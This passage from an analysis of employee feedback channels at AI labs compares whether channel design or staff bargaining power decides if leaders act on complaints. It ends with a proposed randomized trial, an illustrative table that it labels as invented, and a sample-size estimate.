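All of these channels favour employees over the contractors who do much of the data labelling. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), based on interviews with people organising technology workers, found that workers in insecure jobs usually campaigned first for fair pay and job security. Many still cared about what their work was for. One data worker described feeling powerless after realising that their labels might have helped to train AI weapons.

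A DeepMind employee could sign a letter or ask a question at an all-hands meeting. A contractor may not have an account on the company's Slack, and the lab can end their work without dismissing them. Their legal position is also uncertain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identified whether whistleblower protection should cover contractors as a central question for AI. More open Slack threads or more accurate votes would not help people who can't use them.

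### Design or bargaining power

A simpler explanation for most of the lab cases is that leaders listen to staff who are hard to replace, whatever channel they use. On this view, OpenAI's researchers got an answer about Brockman's money because Anthropic would have hired them, and they would have got one by email too. Recruiters would have failed in any channel. The channels might seem to matter when they don't, because people who are hard to replace can safely choose the most public ones.

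Letters from Google staff about military work seem to support this explanation. Staff succeeded in 2018 but not in 2026, when some employees said they had less bargaining power. But Google had closed many internal mailing lists in the meantime, so the channel had changed too.

The garment factory study is the best evidence that a channel's design matters independently of bargaining power. The researchers assigned workers to survey methods at random, so the groups should have had about the same bargaining power, yet those who could deny their answers reported far more harassment. This shows that design affects who speaks, but not that the company acted on what they said. The research on anonymous feedback comes closer to showing how criticism affects action, since managers changed their behaviour less when they couldn't see who was criticising them.

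The effect of a channel's design probably also depends on how much bargaining power staff have. NYU Stern summarises a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which employees who felt powerless were more likely to keep quiet. The effect was much smaller when they thought their supervisor was open to input. A channel that obliges leaders to reply might therefore help a recruiter more than a star researcher, who would have spoken up anyway.

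To tell the two explanations apart, a lab would have to vary the channel while keeping the complainants' bargaining power the same. It could randomly send half of all complaints about strategy to an open thread and the rest to a panel that had to reply, then count how often leaders changed a plan in each case. The figures below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

| What decides the outcome | Researchers, thread | Researchers, panel | Recruiters, thread | Recruiters, panel |
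|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power only | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Design only | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 20% | 30% | 5% | 15% |

Google could more easily compare the questions executives answered before and after April 2024, when Ask replaced Dory, using records it presumably already has. Its staff did not suddenly become easier or harder to replace that month, so if executives began to answer noticeably different questions, the new tool would be the most likely cause. The comparison would show which questions got answers, but not whether any plan changed.

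To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 30%, the full trial would need about 62 complaints in each of the four groups, or nearly 250 in all. At 100 strategy disputes a year, that would take about two and a half years, and the lab's strategy and workforce would probably change in that time.
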